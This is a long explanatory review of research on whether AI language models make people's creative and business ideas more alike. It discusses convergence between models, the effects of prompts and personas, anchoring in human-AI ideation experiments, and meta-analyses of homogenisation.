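Founders may not get more varied ideas by switching models, because different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known test of this, Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and put each one 50 times to each of 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Answers to a question from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average.

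Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the comparison makes the convergence look larger than it is. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score well above random pairs even if they contain different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their models and paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. The typical pair scored between 0.70 and 0.72. A similarity of 0.71 between two companies' models is therefore roughly what one would see if they had proposed different ideas.

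Some convergence remains under this stricter comparison. The share of pairs that Jiang and colleagues found above 0.8 was two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Classifying answers without embeddings also shows convergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of their narrowest topics, but across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers they could classify. At least 23% of pairs of users would then receive the same idea (0.48²), even if each user picked one of the 15 models at random.

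People might be just as predictable, since they have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven companies: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Command R Plus, Jamba 1.5 Large and Phi 3 medium. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a hammer, another for a chain of associated words, and the last for ten words as unrelated as possible. The answers are short lists, so writing style has less influence on the results.

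*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that encouraged creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. This is good evidence that changing supplier doesn't restore human variety on simple tasks. However, listing words is very different from coming up with a business, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

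In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to a founder's. They wrote 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. They varied the briefs with adjectives and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B, using 25 prompts. The average distance between ideas ranged from 0.403 for Qwen to 0.485 for Llama. Service briefs drew the most conventional ideas, which suggests that relying on a model may hurt founders of service businesses more.

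The five models produced similar ideas, which shared many keywords and leaned strongly towards digital technology. All five might well suggest an app or a sensor to a founder with an irrigation brief. But Carichon and colleagues did not give the briefs to people, and a group of human founders might lean towards digital technology too. Their study supports the claim that the companies' models produce overlapping ideas, but it does not show that these ideas overlap more than people's do.

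Models from different companies may also be becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured the distance only between models from different companies. When the task was to find new uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On everyday open-ended questions it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

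Qiu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared embeddings of whole answers, with the distance between model families falling by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. The sentence-level measure is probably the better guide to content, because it correlated more strongly with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42 for whole answers). Models from different companies may therefore be converging on themes while becoming less alike in their details. Two founders using different models could both be steered towards study aids and still receive different product ideas.

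### Pooling ideas from several companies

Terwiesch and colleagues report the most encouraging result for founders. They pooled 25 ideas from each of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The pool scored 0.763, not significantly different from the students' 0.773.

A rough calculation shows how the pool reached 0.763. Its 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,200 join two ideas from the same model. Those pairs would have had an average distance of about 0.74, the mean of the four models' own scores, so the 3,750 pairs that join different models must have averaged about 0.77. Ideas from two companies' models were therefore about as far apart as ideas from two students, but two ideas from the same model were only slightly closer, so pooling added little variety.

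It might do less for founders who take the first suggestion, because different companies' models can most often give the same answer, as they did with the river metaphor. This may be one reason why spreading users across suppliers in the experiment described earlier did not recover the lost variety. Asking several models for long lists is likely to help a founder more than asking a different chatbot one question.

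### Shared training data

Researchers often attribute the similarity between different companies' models to overlapping training data. In a Duke University article, Wenger said she expected limited diversity because commercial models "have all been trained on the same dataset", meaning the whole internet. This was the hunch behind her study, not a finding. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI models with human legal judgements, argues that shared collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, probably add to the similarity, but it does not test this.

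The researchers who measured the similarity are more cautious about its cause. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination by AI-written text as possible explanations, and note that companies keep the details of their training private. Patel and colleagues warn that their method can't detect shared data, common training techniques or distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. Researchers have shown that models from different companies give similar answers, but any claim about how much of this comes from shared text is an inference.

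Two other explanations fit the same facts. Preference training made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 more alike after they had finished learning from web text, so later training can also add similarity. The models may also resemble each other because they have all learned what people commonly write. If most writers compare time to a river, two models trained on separate halves of the web would both learn to do so.

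Researchers could separate these causes by training several models on text that either overlaps or doesn't, giving them all the same later training, and comparing the ideas they generate. They would then keep the text the same and vary the later training. If the results showed that preference training was the main cause, developers could loosen it, but if the models mostly reflect common human habits, the variety would have to come from what founders put into the prompt.

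## How prompts and other inputs narrow or widen the ideas

Founders choose what they type into a model, though few can retrain it. A short request like "give me a business idea" doesn't specify the customer, the problem, the form of the product or its price, so the model fills in all four from the same probabilities for everyone who types it.

Suppose two founders have a 40% chance of getting the same answer each time the model makes one of those four choices. If the choices are independent, the founders receive the same complete idea 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each founder instead names a customer and a problem from their own working life, with a 2% chance of matching on each, and the model chooses only the form and the price, the chance of a complete match falls to about one in 16,000.

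Adding detail to prompts does not make ideas more varied if founders all take the detail from the same source. If two founders copy the customer and the problem from a widely read market report, and have an 80% chance of agreeing on each, their ideas match about 10% of the time. That is four times the rate for the one-line request, even though their prompts are longer. A popular template for idea prompts could have the same effect.

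### Thirty-five prompts for the same brief

Meincke and colleagues tested how much a prompt's wording alone could widen the range of a model's ideas. They wrote 35 versions of the college-products brief and ran each about ten times, asking GPT-4 for 100 ideas per session. They scored each session by the average similarity between its ideas, so a lower score means more variety. Ideas from the plain brief scored 0.377, compared with 0.243 for the MBA students' ideas.

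Most prompt changes made little difference. Telling the model to act as Steve Jobs lowered the score to 0.368, offering it a tip gave 0.374, and saying please gave 0.383. The persona of an "extremely creative entrepreneur" did better, at 0.348, but a plain "entrepreneur" scored 0.406, worse than no persona. The worst score, 0.432, came from telling the model how similar the existing ideas were. Meincke and colleagues warn that chance may explain some of these differences.

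Founders often paste in material that other founders also have, and three of the prompts included similar material. One contained a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming, another a Stanford article on design thinking, and the third some successful ideas from earlier research. They scored 0.387, 0.392 and 0.403, so each made the ideas slightly more alike. None of this material was market data, and the scores measure only variety within one session. The effect between founders could be larger, because the same pasted examples would pull all their sessions towards the same ideas.

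A step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompt came closest to the students, at 0.255. Its steps were to list 100 short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, and only then write the descriptions. The model could therefore compare all the titles before choosing any product.

However, Meincke and colleagues ran this prompt on a newer version of GPT-4 because the older version, which produced most of the other scores, could not handle so much text. In later tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 release of the newer version, scored about 0.244 with only the plain brief. The change of model may therefore explain most of the improvement.

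A second test is fairer because Meincke and colleagues ran both prompts on the newer model and generated about 1,200 ideas with each. Repeats made up 13.8% of the ideas from the plain prompt and 11.7% of those from the step-by-step prompt. The researchers estimate that the step-by-step prompt could produce about 4,700 different ideas and the plain prompt about 3,700. The step-by-step prompt's advantage was greatest between 100 and 500 ideas and disappeared by about 800. The researchers discarded around 15% of runs because the model had skipped the revision step, so a founder using the same prompt would sometimes gain less.

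### Personas, constraints and needs that people identified

Terwiesch and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on GPT-4o, including several that added something different to each session. The table gives the average distance between ideas, so a higher score here means more variety.

| Method | What GPT-4o received besides the brief | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Students | (no AI) | 0.773 |
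| Random personas | A different student's background in each session | 0.757 |
| Human needs | A student's idea, with a request to solve the same problem another way | 0.739 |
| Random constraints | A different design requirement in each session | 0.735 |
| Step by step | Instructions to draft, revise and then describe | 0.698 |
| Random sonnets | A different Shakespeare sonnet in each session | 0.686 |
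| Plain brief | Nothing | 0.679 |
| Bolder ideas | 100 existing ideas, with two rounds of requests to make each bolder | 0.575 |
| Separate sessions | Nothing, and a request for only one idea | 0.452 |

The step-by-step prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap between the plain brief and the students, which fits the suspicion that much of the prompt's earlier success came from the newer model. Personas and constraints closed far more of the gap. One session might begin by telling the model that it was a nursing student who worked night shifts, and another might require a product that folds flat to fit in an envelope. The sonnets added just as much randomness, but they had nothing to do with products and barely helped.

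In the human-needs method, GPT-4o received each student's idea and proposed ten other solutions to the same problem, and the researchers picked one of the ten at random. The resulting ideas were nearly as varied as the students' own. This suggests that much of the sameness in AI ideas comes from the model choosing the same needs, such as a tidy desk or a charged phone. The students never saw the model's solutions, though. Terwiesch and colleagues note that strong AI ideas might lead people to work on different needs than they otherwise would, and founders who see the same strong ideas could end up working on the same needs.

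The researchers also varied how unusual the personas were. In this comparison, ideas from a varied group of student personas, including a pre-med biology major and a jazz musician, fell 0.029 short of the human students' average distance (the shortfall in the table above is 0.016). Ideas from near-identical first-year business student personas, such as an accounting major who planned to become a certified accountant, fell short by 0.088, almost as much as the plain brief's 0.094. A persona therefore did little when every session had nearly the same one. Founders who describe themselves honestly to a chatbot may run into this problem if they come from the same business schools or the same industry.

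More eccentric personas did not help further. Ideas from the Mars colonist and sentient cloud personas fell short by 0.055 and clustered in parts of the solution space that the students had rarely explored. Among the constraints, extreme but possible ones, such as having to fit inside a walnut shell, worked best, falling short by only 0.018. Practical ones, such as charging over USB-C, fell short by 0.082. Strictness alone does not explain the ranking, because the mildest constraints, such as coming in more than one colour, did better than the practical ones.

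### One founder's list and the overlap between founders

In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the students' score of 0.243 measures how far apart the ideas of different people were, while each AI score measures how far apart the ideas in a single session were. A founder who reaches 0.255 with a good prompt therefore has a list about as varied as the ideas of a whole class. But if a hundred founders use that prompt, they could all get much the same list.

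The scores from Terwiesch and colleagues come closer to measuring how similar separate users' ideas would be. For the persona and constraint methods, they ran 20 sessions of 100 ideas each and drew 100 ideas at random from the 2,000, so only about one pair in twenty came from the same session. The persona score therefore shows that sessions with different starting points produce different ideas, but not what would happen if every founder used the same persona. It also doesn't account for selection, since the researchers drew ideas at random and a founder would look for the best one.

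Asking for more ideas has the same limitation. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o. The average fell from 0.546 with a pool of 100 to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, but a distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52. Using the same embedding model, Meincke and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.55 between a wristband that charges a phone and a belt with storage pockets. So even with 1,000 ideas, the closest match to a typical student idea was usually a different product, although differences in writing style probably account for some of the distance.

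Longer lists can even make founders converge. The plain prompt can supply an estimated 3,700 different ideas. Suppose the model offers each with equal probability and all founders agree on which are best. If a hundred founders each ask for ten ideas and pursue the best one, they will pursue about 94 different products. If each asks for 1,000 ideas, every founder will have a better idea, but they will pursue only about 14 different products because their lists contain many of the same top ones. With the step-by-step prompt, which can supply 4,700 ideas, they would still pursue only about 17.

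Real founders disagree about which ideas are best, so they would spread out more than this. But the model offers some ideas more often than others, which has the opposite effect. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas that Meincke and colleagues drew from their prompts, three products (a collapsible laundry hamper, a portable smoothie maker and a bedside caddy) appeared 85 times in all. If 3,700 ideas had been equally likely, those three would have appeared about once in total. Common ideas also tended to come early in the model's answers, so the short lists that most people ask for would overlap more than the calculation implies.

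One of the 35 prompts simulated this kind of choice. Meincke and colleagues ran 40 sessions of 30 ideas each and combined them into ten groups of four. GPT-4 then chose and refined the best ten of each group's 120 ideas. The hundred chosen ideas had an average similarity of 0.393, slightly higher than the 0.377 for a plain list. The difference is small, and people might choose differently from GPT-4, but choosing from four times as many ideas as a single session offers did not make the chosen ideas more varied.

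The same researchers found little overlap between the first 50 ideas from different prompts, so founders who word their requests differently should get different lists. Neither team tested the harder case, in which many people use the same improved prompt and each picks one idea. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) comes closer because it measures the variety of a group's finished work. It repeats Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, in which people wrote with the help of a model's plot ideas, but takes those ideas from a range of AI personas instead of one standard prompt. Each persona's plots were less varied, but the personas differed enough to preserve the diversity of the stories as a whole.

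Using different personas is nearly the opposite of using a widening prompt, which gives each user a broad list but may give everyone the same one. In the story experiment, a group stayed diverse although each source of ideas was narrow, but the researchers had made sure the personas differed. Founders who have never met have nobody to coordinate their personas, and may well copy the same recommended one.

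### Asking for a less obvious idea

Founders who ask a model for less obvious ideas may end up with more similar ones. In the "bolder ideas" method in the table above, GPT-4o received 100 ideas and the instruction "to make this idea bolder", applied twice to each one. The average distance between the ideas fell to 0.575, and many of the revised products had an added scent. The model appears to make products bolder in a narrow range of ways, so the instruction moved every idea in a similar direction.

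Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports that 73% of the answers about a life-changing book named *Man's Search for Meaning*, and 90% of those about what to study recommended computer science. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer did not make their answers more varied, because they switched to the same second answer.

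A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model gives one idea a 50% probability, a second 20%, and thirty others 1% each. Two founders would receive the same idea about 29% of the time. If both tell the model to leave out the most obvious idea, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion, the second idea rises to 40% and the founders still match about 17% of the time. The shared instruction steers both of them away from the first idea and towards the second. If it made the model favour the second idea more strongly, they could match more often than they did without it.

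Collier's test is one person's experiment, and none of the questions Neely describes asked for a product. Collier also ran the models without memory or a system prompt, and a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations might give more personal answers. Someone else redid the count from his published data and got slightly different figures but the same pattern. ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026) describes a much smaller test with similar results on more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The company asked 12 models three times each for their most controversial opinion of people, and 29 of the 35 answers were that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth.

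### Random numbers and private information

According to Neely, Collier found two things that did change the answers: a random number to choose with, and specific details about the user's situation. For instance, a founder could ask for a numbered list of a hundred ideas and use a random number to pick one.

A number used to choose an idea at random has to come from outside the model. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik asked models to choose a random number between 1 and 6, and every model's most common answer was 4. At least one model from each major AI company chose 4 every time. If a hundred founders asked their chatbots to choose an idea at random from similar lists, they might therefore get number 4, whereas rolling dice would spread out their choices.

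In the earlier calculation with 3,700 ideas, a hundred founders who chose at random would pursue about 99 different products, however long their lists were. But each founder would on average get an ordinary idea and lose the main benefit of a long list, which is the chance to find an exceptional one. Founders could limit this loss by choosing at random from a shortlist of good ideas, though their shortlists might then overlap. Few founders have a reason to choose at random, because the group would gain variety while each founder would get a weaker idea on average.

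Private information can make founders' ideas differ without that sacrifice. A night-shift nurse can prompt the model with a problem from her ward that few others will describe, and her knowledge of the ward may also make the product better. The human-needs experiment supports only the claim about variety, since the model's solutions stayed varied when each one started from a different person's problem.

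Other evidence suggests that detailed prompts can still produce generic advice. Researchers led by a team at Esade, a business school in Barcelona, asked models including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for strategic advice tens of thousands of times. They received near-identical recommendations whatever the industry, context or amount of detail, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the models tended to give answers that matched current buzzwords rather than those that best fitted the scenario, which the researchers called "trendslop".

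The two findings may differ because the questions were different. General strategic advice, such as a recommendation to collaborate more, can apply to almost any company, so the details of one company need not change it. A product has to meet a particular need, so a problem on a hospital ward rules out ideas such as a desk organiser. If this explanation is right, private information will make founders' ideas differ most when they ask what to make for a customer they know, and least when they ask broad questions about which markets are promising or how to compete.

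## What people do with the model's suggestions

Two founders who get the same suggestion from a chatbot end up with similar ideas only if both use it. A person can keep or lose their own direction at three points. Anchoring is the pull a suggestion has on a person's thinking once they have seen it, whether or not they mean to follow it. Selection is choosing which idea to pursue, and editing is changing that idea into something of one's own.

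The effect of selection depends on which suggestions people accept, as well as how many. Suppose a chatbot gives the same popular idea to 50 of 100 founders and a different idea to each of the others. Two founders chosen at random have about a 25% chance of receiving the same idea. If each founder has a 50% chance of accepting any suggestion, the chance that both pursue the same idea falls to about 6% (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if only the popular idea is good enough to accept, half the founders still reject their suggestions, and the chance of a match stays at about 25%.

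### Anchoring on a story idea

Doshi and Hauser's experiment on short stories measured anchoring directly. They recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Every request sent GPT-4 the same one-line prompt for a three-sentence story summary. The writers could not change the prompt or paste the answer into their story.

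Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to GPT-4, rated the stories' novelty and usefulness on nine-point scales. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a book. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4% and usefulness ratings by 3.7%, and access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

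The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range. The 0.87-point increase slightly understates the effect on the people who used the idea, because 18 of the 100 writers in the one-idea group never asked for theirs. If the offer had no effect on those 18, the increase among the other 82 was about 1.06 points.

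A test for anchoring compared the stories with GPT-4's ideas. Stories written without AI had an average similarity score of 82.85 against a random AI idea on the same topic, presumably because the shared topic made any two texts similar. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 scored about four points higher against the first idea the writer had received. Writers who could request up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, yet their stories stayed almost as close to the first idea as those of writers who could request only one. They may have stuck with the first idea, or GPT-4 may have given them several similar ones. The writers typed every sentence themselves, so putting an idea into one's own words does not remove its influence.

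Anchoring would not make stories more alike if each writer were anchored to a different idea. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* repeated the story experiment with varied plot ideas and attributes the original loss of diversity to the uniform prompt, not to AI help as such. Founders write their own prompts, so the original experiment, in which everyone shared one, may overstate how much anchoring makes founders' ideas converge.

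### A chatbot compared with a deck of cards

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, in 2023) with another creative aid rather than with no help. The aid was Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with short instructions such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed the responses of 33, roughly a third each students, creative professionals and people in other jobs. With each tool, participants did one task improving a product (a stuffed toy or a jigsaw puzzle) and one imagining the consequences of an impossible event, such as gravity becoming very weak. The researchers asked for as many ideas as possible in eight minutes per task, including ideas that no one else would think of.

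People produced about 15% more ideas per task with ChatGPT, and these covered about 27% more categories. Each person's ideas were about as far apart with ChatGPT as with the cards, with average distances of 0.65 and 0.66 from that person's own average idea. But the distance from the average of everybody's ideas fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a gap a little under half of the typical spread between participants (Cohen's d = 0.47). So ChatGPT made people's ideas more alike without narrowing each person's range, which is the pattern Lu and colleagues expect among entrepreneurs.

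The evidence for the group effect is fairly weak (p = 0.038, with a confidence interval for the difference of 0.00 to 0.07). The researchers also did not detect a difference in the number of ideas that no other participant had, which averaged 0.74 with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards. With only 33 people, they could easily have missed a real difference.

ChatGPT made people's ideas more alike than the cards did, though Anderson and colleagues had thought that a small, fixed deck shared by everyone might have the stronger effect. Their explanation is that a card gives no answer. To apply "Turn it upside down" to a jigsaw puzzle, a person has to work out what it could mean, and their own experience shapes the result. ChatGPT's answers come finished, so the person can adopt them without adding anything. A founder who asks a chatbot for questions to put to customers may therefore keep more of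 their own direction than one who asks it for product ideas, though the researchers didn't test that.

An earlier essay-writing experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023) fits this explanation. People's essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they wrote with the basic GPT-3. The basic model continues a text instead of replying to a request, so its output probably looks less like a finished answer. The result also fits the evidence that the later stages of training reduce the variety of a model's output.

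Only one participant copied a whole ChatGPT response without changing it. Fifteen of the original 36 mostly copied and pasted, nearly always selectively. Fourteen mixed copied ideas with modified ones and their own, and six avoided direct copying. Although almost everyone selected or edited the suggestions, their ideas still moved closer together. A suggestion may also influence people who avoid its wording. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Bhat and others in which a model's suggested phrases changed what people wrote even when they disliked the suggestions.

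Of the 36 people, 31 pasted in the wording of the task as their prompt. In this small sample, those who tried something more inventive, such as asking ChatGPT to answer as a scientist or an athlete, did not produce measurably more distinct ideas.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that people corrected for repetition in their own lists but not across the group because they could see only their own ideas. A participant could keep going until their list looked varied, and one complained that ChatGPT repeated itself, saying "When I want more, I want different more." But no participant could see what the others had written. Anderson and colleagues propose that a tool could warn users when a suggestion resembles one it has already given other people. Unlike the participants, founders can look up which products are already on sale, but they can't see the plans of people who recently asked the same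 question.

### Gifts, toys and the dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known claim that ChatGPT narrows people's ideas comes from a reanalysis of experiments run for another purpose by researchers who dispute the claim. Lee and Chung (2024) had adults solve everyday creative problems, such as coming up with a gift or finding a new use for an object. Some participants used ChatGPT, some searched the web and others worked alone. Judges rated the ChatGPT users' answers as more creative. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reran the analysis and reproduced the main results. They list six randomised experiments with GPT-3.5, with effects between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations, which are large gains for a single user. However, ChatGPT was good at improving ideas incrementally and did not produce radically new ones,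 according to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, a summary of the study for journalists.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed the answers from five experiments to measure how similar they were to one another. In 37 of 45 comparisons, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than those of people who worked in other ways. The same reanalysis found the nine identical names for the fan-and-brick toy. The 45 comparisons come from five sets of participants, whose answers the researchers compared several times with different measures, so the count is better read as a result that appeared in most of the five experiments and did not depend on the choice of measure.

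One of the five did not show a clear drop. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers explained that the task may have been so constrained that people had little room to differ even without AI. The participants had also typed similar prompts, so the model was not the only source of the overlap.

The people who searched the web are the most useful comparison for founders, who would seldom work without any information. In the toy experiment, the web searchers had the most unique concepts, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). A search engine is also a shared input, and two people who type the same words will see much the same pages. But as with the cards, people still have to make an idea out of what they see. Axios adds that the researchers used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more varied but still much less varied than people's.

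Lee and Chung replied in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the reanalysis, summarise their objection as follows: the original tasks came from everyday life rather than business, and they measured individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group. The first point is a fair limit on what the result can show about companies. Choosing a gift has little in common with choosing a market, and a person loses nothing by giving the same gift as a stranger.

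To find out whether a tool makes strangers' ideas more alike, researchers need people who work separately on the same problem and are randomly assigned to use the tool or not. Lee and Chung's experiments met these conditions, although they were designed to answer a different question. Their participants were trying to be creative individually, so they had no reason to avoid ideas that others might also have. Anderson and colleagues did ask for ideas that no one else would think of, and they still found some convergence.

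### A contest for business ideas

Of these studies, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) is the closest to a founder's work. It compared human entries to a circular-economy contest with business ideas that people had guided AI models to produce. The contest asked for sustainable business opportunities based on reuse, regeneration and circular design. According to Terwiesch and colleagues' summary, human judges rated the AI solutions higher for strategic viability and lower for novelty. The AI solutions also resembled one another more than the human entries did, as the earlier comparison of human and AI pools showed.

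AI lowered the novelty of individual ideas in this contest but raised it in the story experiment. A likely reason is that the two studies compared AI with different kinds of people. The story writers were ordinary members of a research panel who had not chosen their topic, and the least creative of them gained most. People who enter a contest about the circular economy have probably thought about the subject before, so the model had less to add. Founders who know their trade are more like the contestants, and for them the model may make an idea more commercially plausible but less novel. The college products showed the same pattern.

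The contest can't show what entrants would have done with a model's suggestions. Its AI solutions came from guided models, while an entrant consulting a chatbot would have combined its suggestions with their own plan. Strategic viability is also a judge's opinion, which doesn't measure whether a firm would have found customers.

### What nineteen studies show together

Individual experiments of this kind are small, so researchers have begun to pool them. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working without it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the same analysis, reports a pooled increase in similarity of d = 0.334 with AI use. The effect held up in sensitivity checks, and publication bias, the tendency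 of journals to favour positive results, did not explain it.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 63% of AI-assisted pieces are more like other people's work than the average unaided piece is, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Someone comparing a handful of pitches would probably not notice the difference.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier synthesis, reports a much larger loss of diversity, of 0.863 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.398 to 1.328), which corresponds to 81% by the same calculation. That estimate rests on only six effect sizes from 1,017 participants, though removing any one study did not change the direction of the result. The newer estimate draws on ten times as many effect sizes and is probably the better guide. Both syntheses find a loss of diversity, and their estimates differ partly because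 the studies they include used different tasks and participants. In the earlier synthesis, the loss varied with the participants' background.

The effect also depends on the kind of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into open-ended divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, where they might list creative uses for a paperclip, and the researchers did not find strong evidence that it differed among divergent thinking, writing and visual art. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article based on the researchers' comments, Dolan (2026) suggests that people with a specific problem rely more on the model's predictable answers.

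This is bad for founders, whose work is mostly constrained. The comparison of human and AI pools is consistent with this, since the gap was smallest for uses of objects and among the largest for business ideas, although the objects task used an older model. This pattern seems to conflict with the explanation for the exception in the toy and gift experiments, that a tightly constrained task left no room for AI to reduce diversity. Both can be true if AI reduces diversity most on moderately constrained tasks. A model will favour a few of the thousands of possible answers to a problem such as improving public transport, but when a task has only a handful of possible answers, people's ideas will overlap even without AI.

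Some of the 19 studies compared essays and artworks made outside the laboratory before and after AI tools spread, and found a small but significant loss of diversity. There were few of these studies, and a change over time can have other causes. In one large study of this type, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues examined the personal statements of 372,793 applicants to American colleges. They hypothesized that language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike, and they conclude that the link between varied words and varied ideas is weakening. Applicants have a strong reason to stand out, so high stakes don't seem to prevent convergence. If the same happens with pitches, founders may take original wording as a sign that their idea is original.

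### Whether the model comes first or later

Researchers often advise people to come up with ideas before using a chatbot. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that starting with human ideas may help a team move in different directions before it brings in AI. Terwiesch recommended to Axios that people use ChatGPT while also coming up with their own ideas and collecting original ones from others. The reasoning is that people who have already written down their own ideas can return to them after the model's suggestions have anchored their thinking. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the effect of AI to fixation, a long-established psychological effect in which seeing an example constrains what people think of next.

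There is little direct evidence for this advice. In the card experiment, 23 of the 36 participants wrote down ideas of their own (5.65 on average) before they used ChatGPT. Their ideas were no more distinct than those of the participants who went straight to the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the order doesn't matter, because participants chose the order themselves and the similarity score averaged 0.99 out of 1 in both groups, which leaves hardly any room for a difference to appear.

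Evidence about what the model does is more helpful than evidence about when it does it. In the tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, rewriting product ideas in a single style left most of the diversity gap in place, so a founder who has chosen a product and asks only for better wording loses little variety. Asking for another solution to a need that a person had identified also kept most of the variety, but asking for bolder versions of finished ideas changed the products themselves and reduced it.

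Using a model to refine an idea can carry less risk of convergence than asking it for a first idea, or just as much, depending on what the founder lets the model decide. Suppose a nurse has an idea for a device that reminds patients to turn over in bed. If she asks a chatbot to shorten her pitch, the device remains hers. If she asks how to make the device more appealing, the chatbot may suggest a companion app with a progress chart, which it may also have suggested to the inventor of a water bottle. The two products would then share their most visible feature, even though she had her idea before she used the chatbot.

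### Ideas after the chatbot is closed

Founders don't use a chatbot for everything, so it matters whether its influence lasts after they stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for a week and tested them again on day 30. Each day that week, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen, and then unlimited time to propose new features for a company's product, such as virtual-reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them worked with GPT-4 and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked without AI on days 1 and 7. The test on day 30 repeated only the listing task, with a sponge.

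The GPT-4 users did better on most measures while they had access to it. Two raters with experience developing new products judged their proposals more likely to succeed on each of the five days. This lead had largely disappeared by day 7. Liu and colleagues report that the groups were equally creative on day 30, although one of their tables shows the former users ahead on novelty.

The table shows the average similarity between the students' answers, with the five days of AI use averaged.

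| Period | Uses of objects: worked alone | Uses of objects: ChatGPT group | Product features: worked alone | Product features: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2 to 6 (AI for one group) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Day 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Day 30 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |

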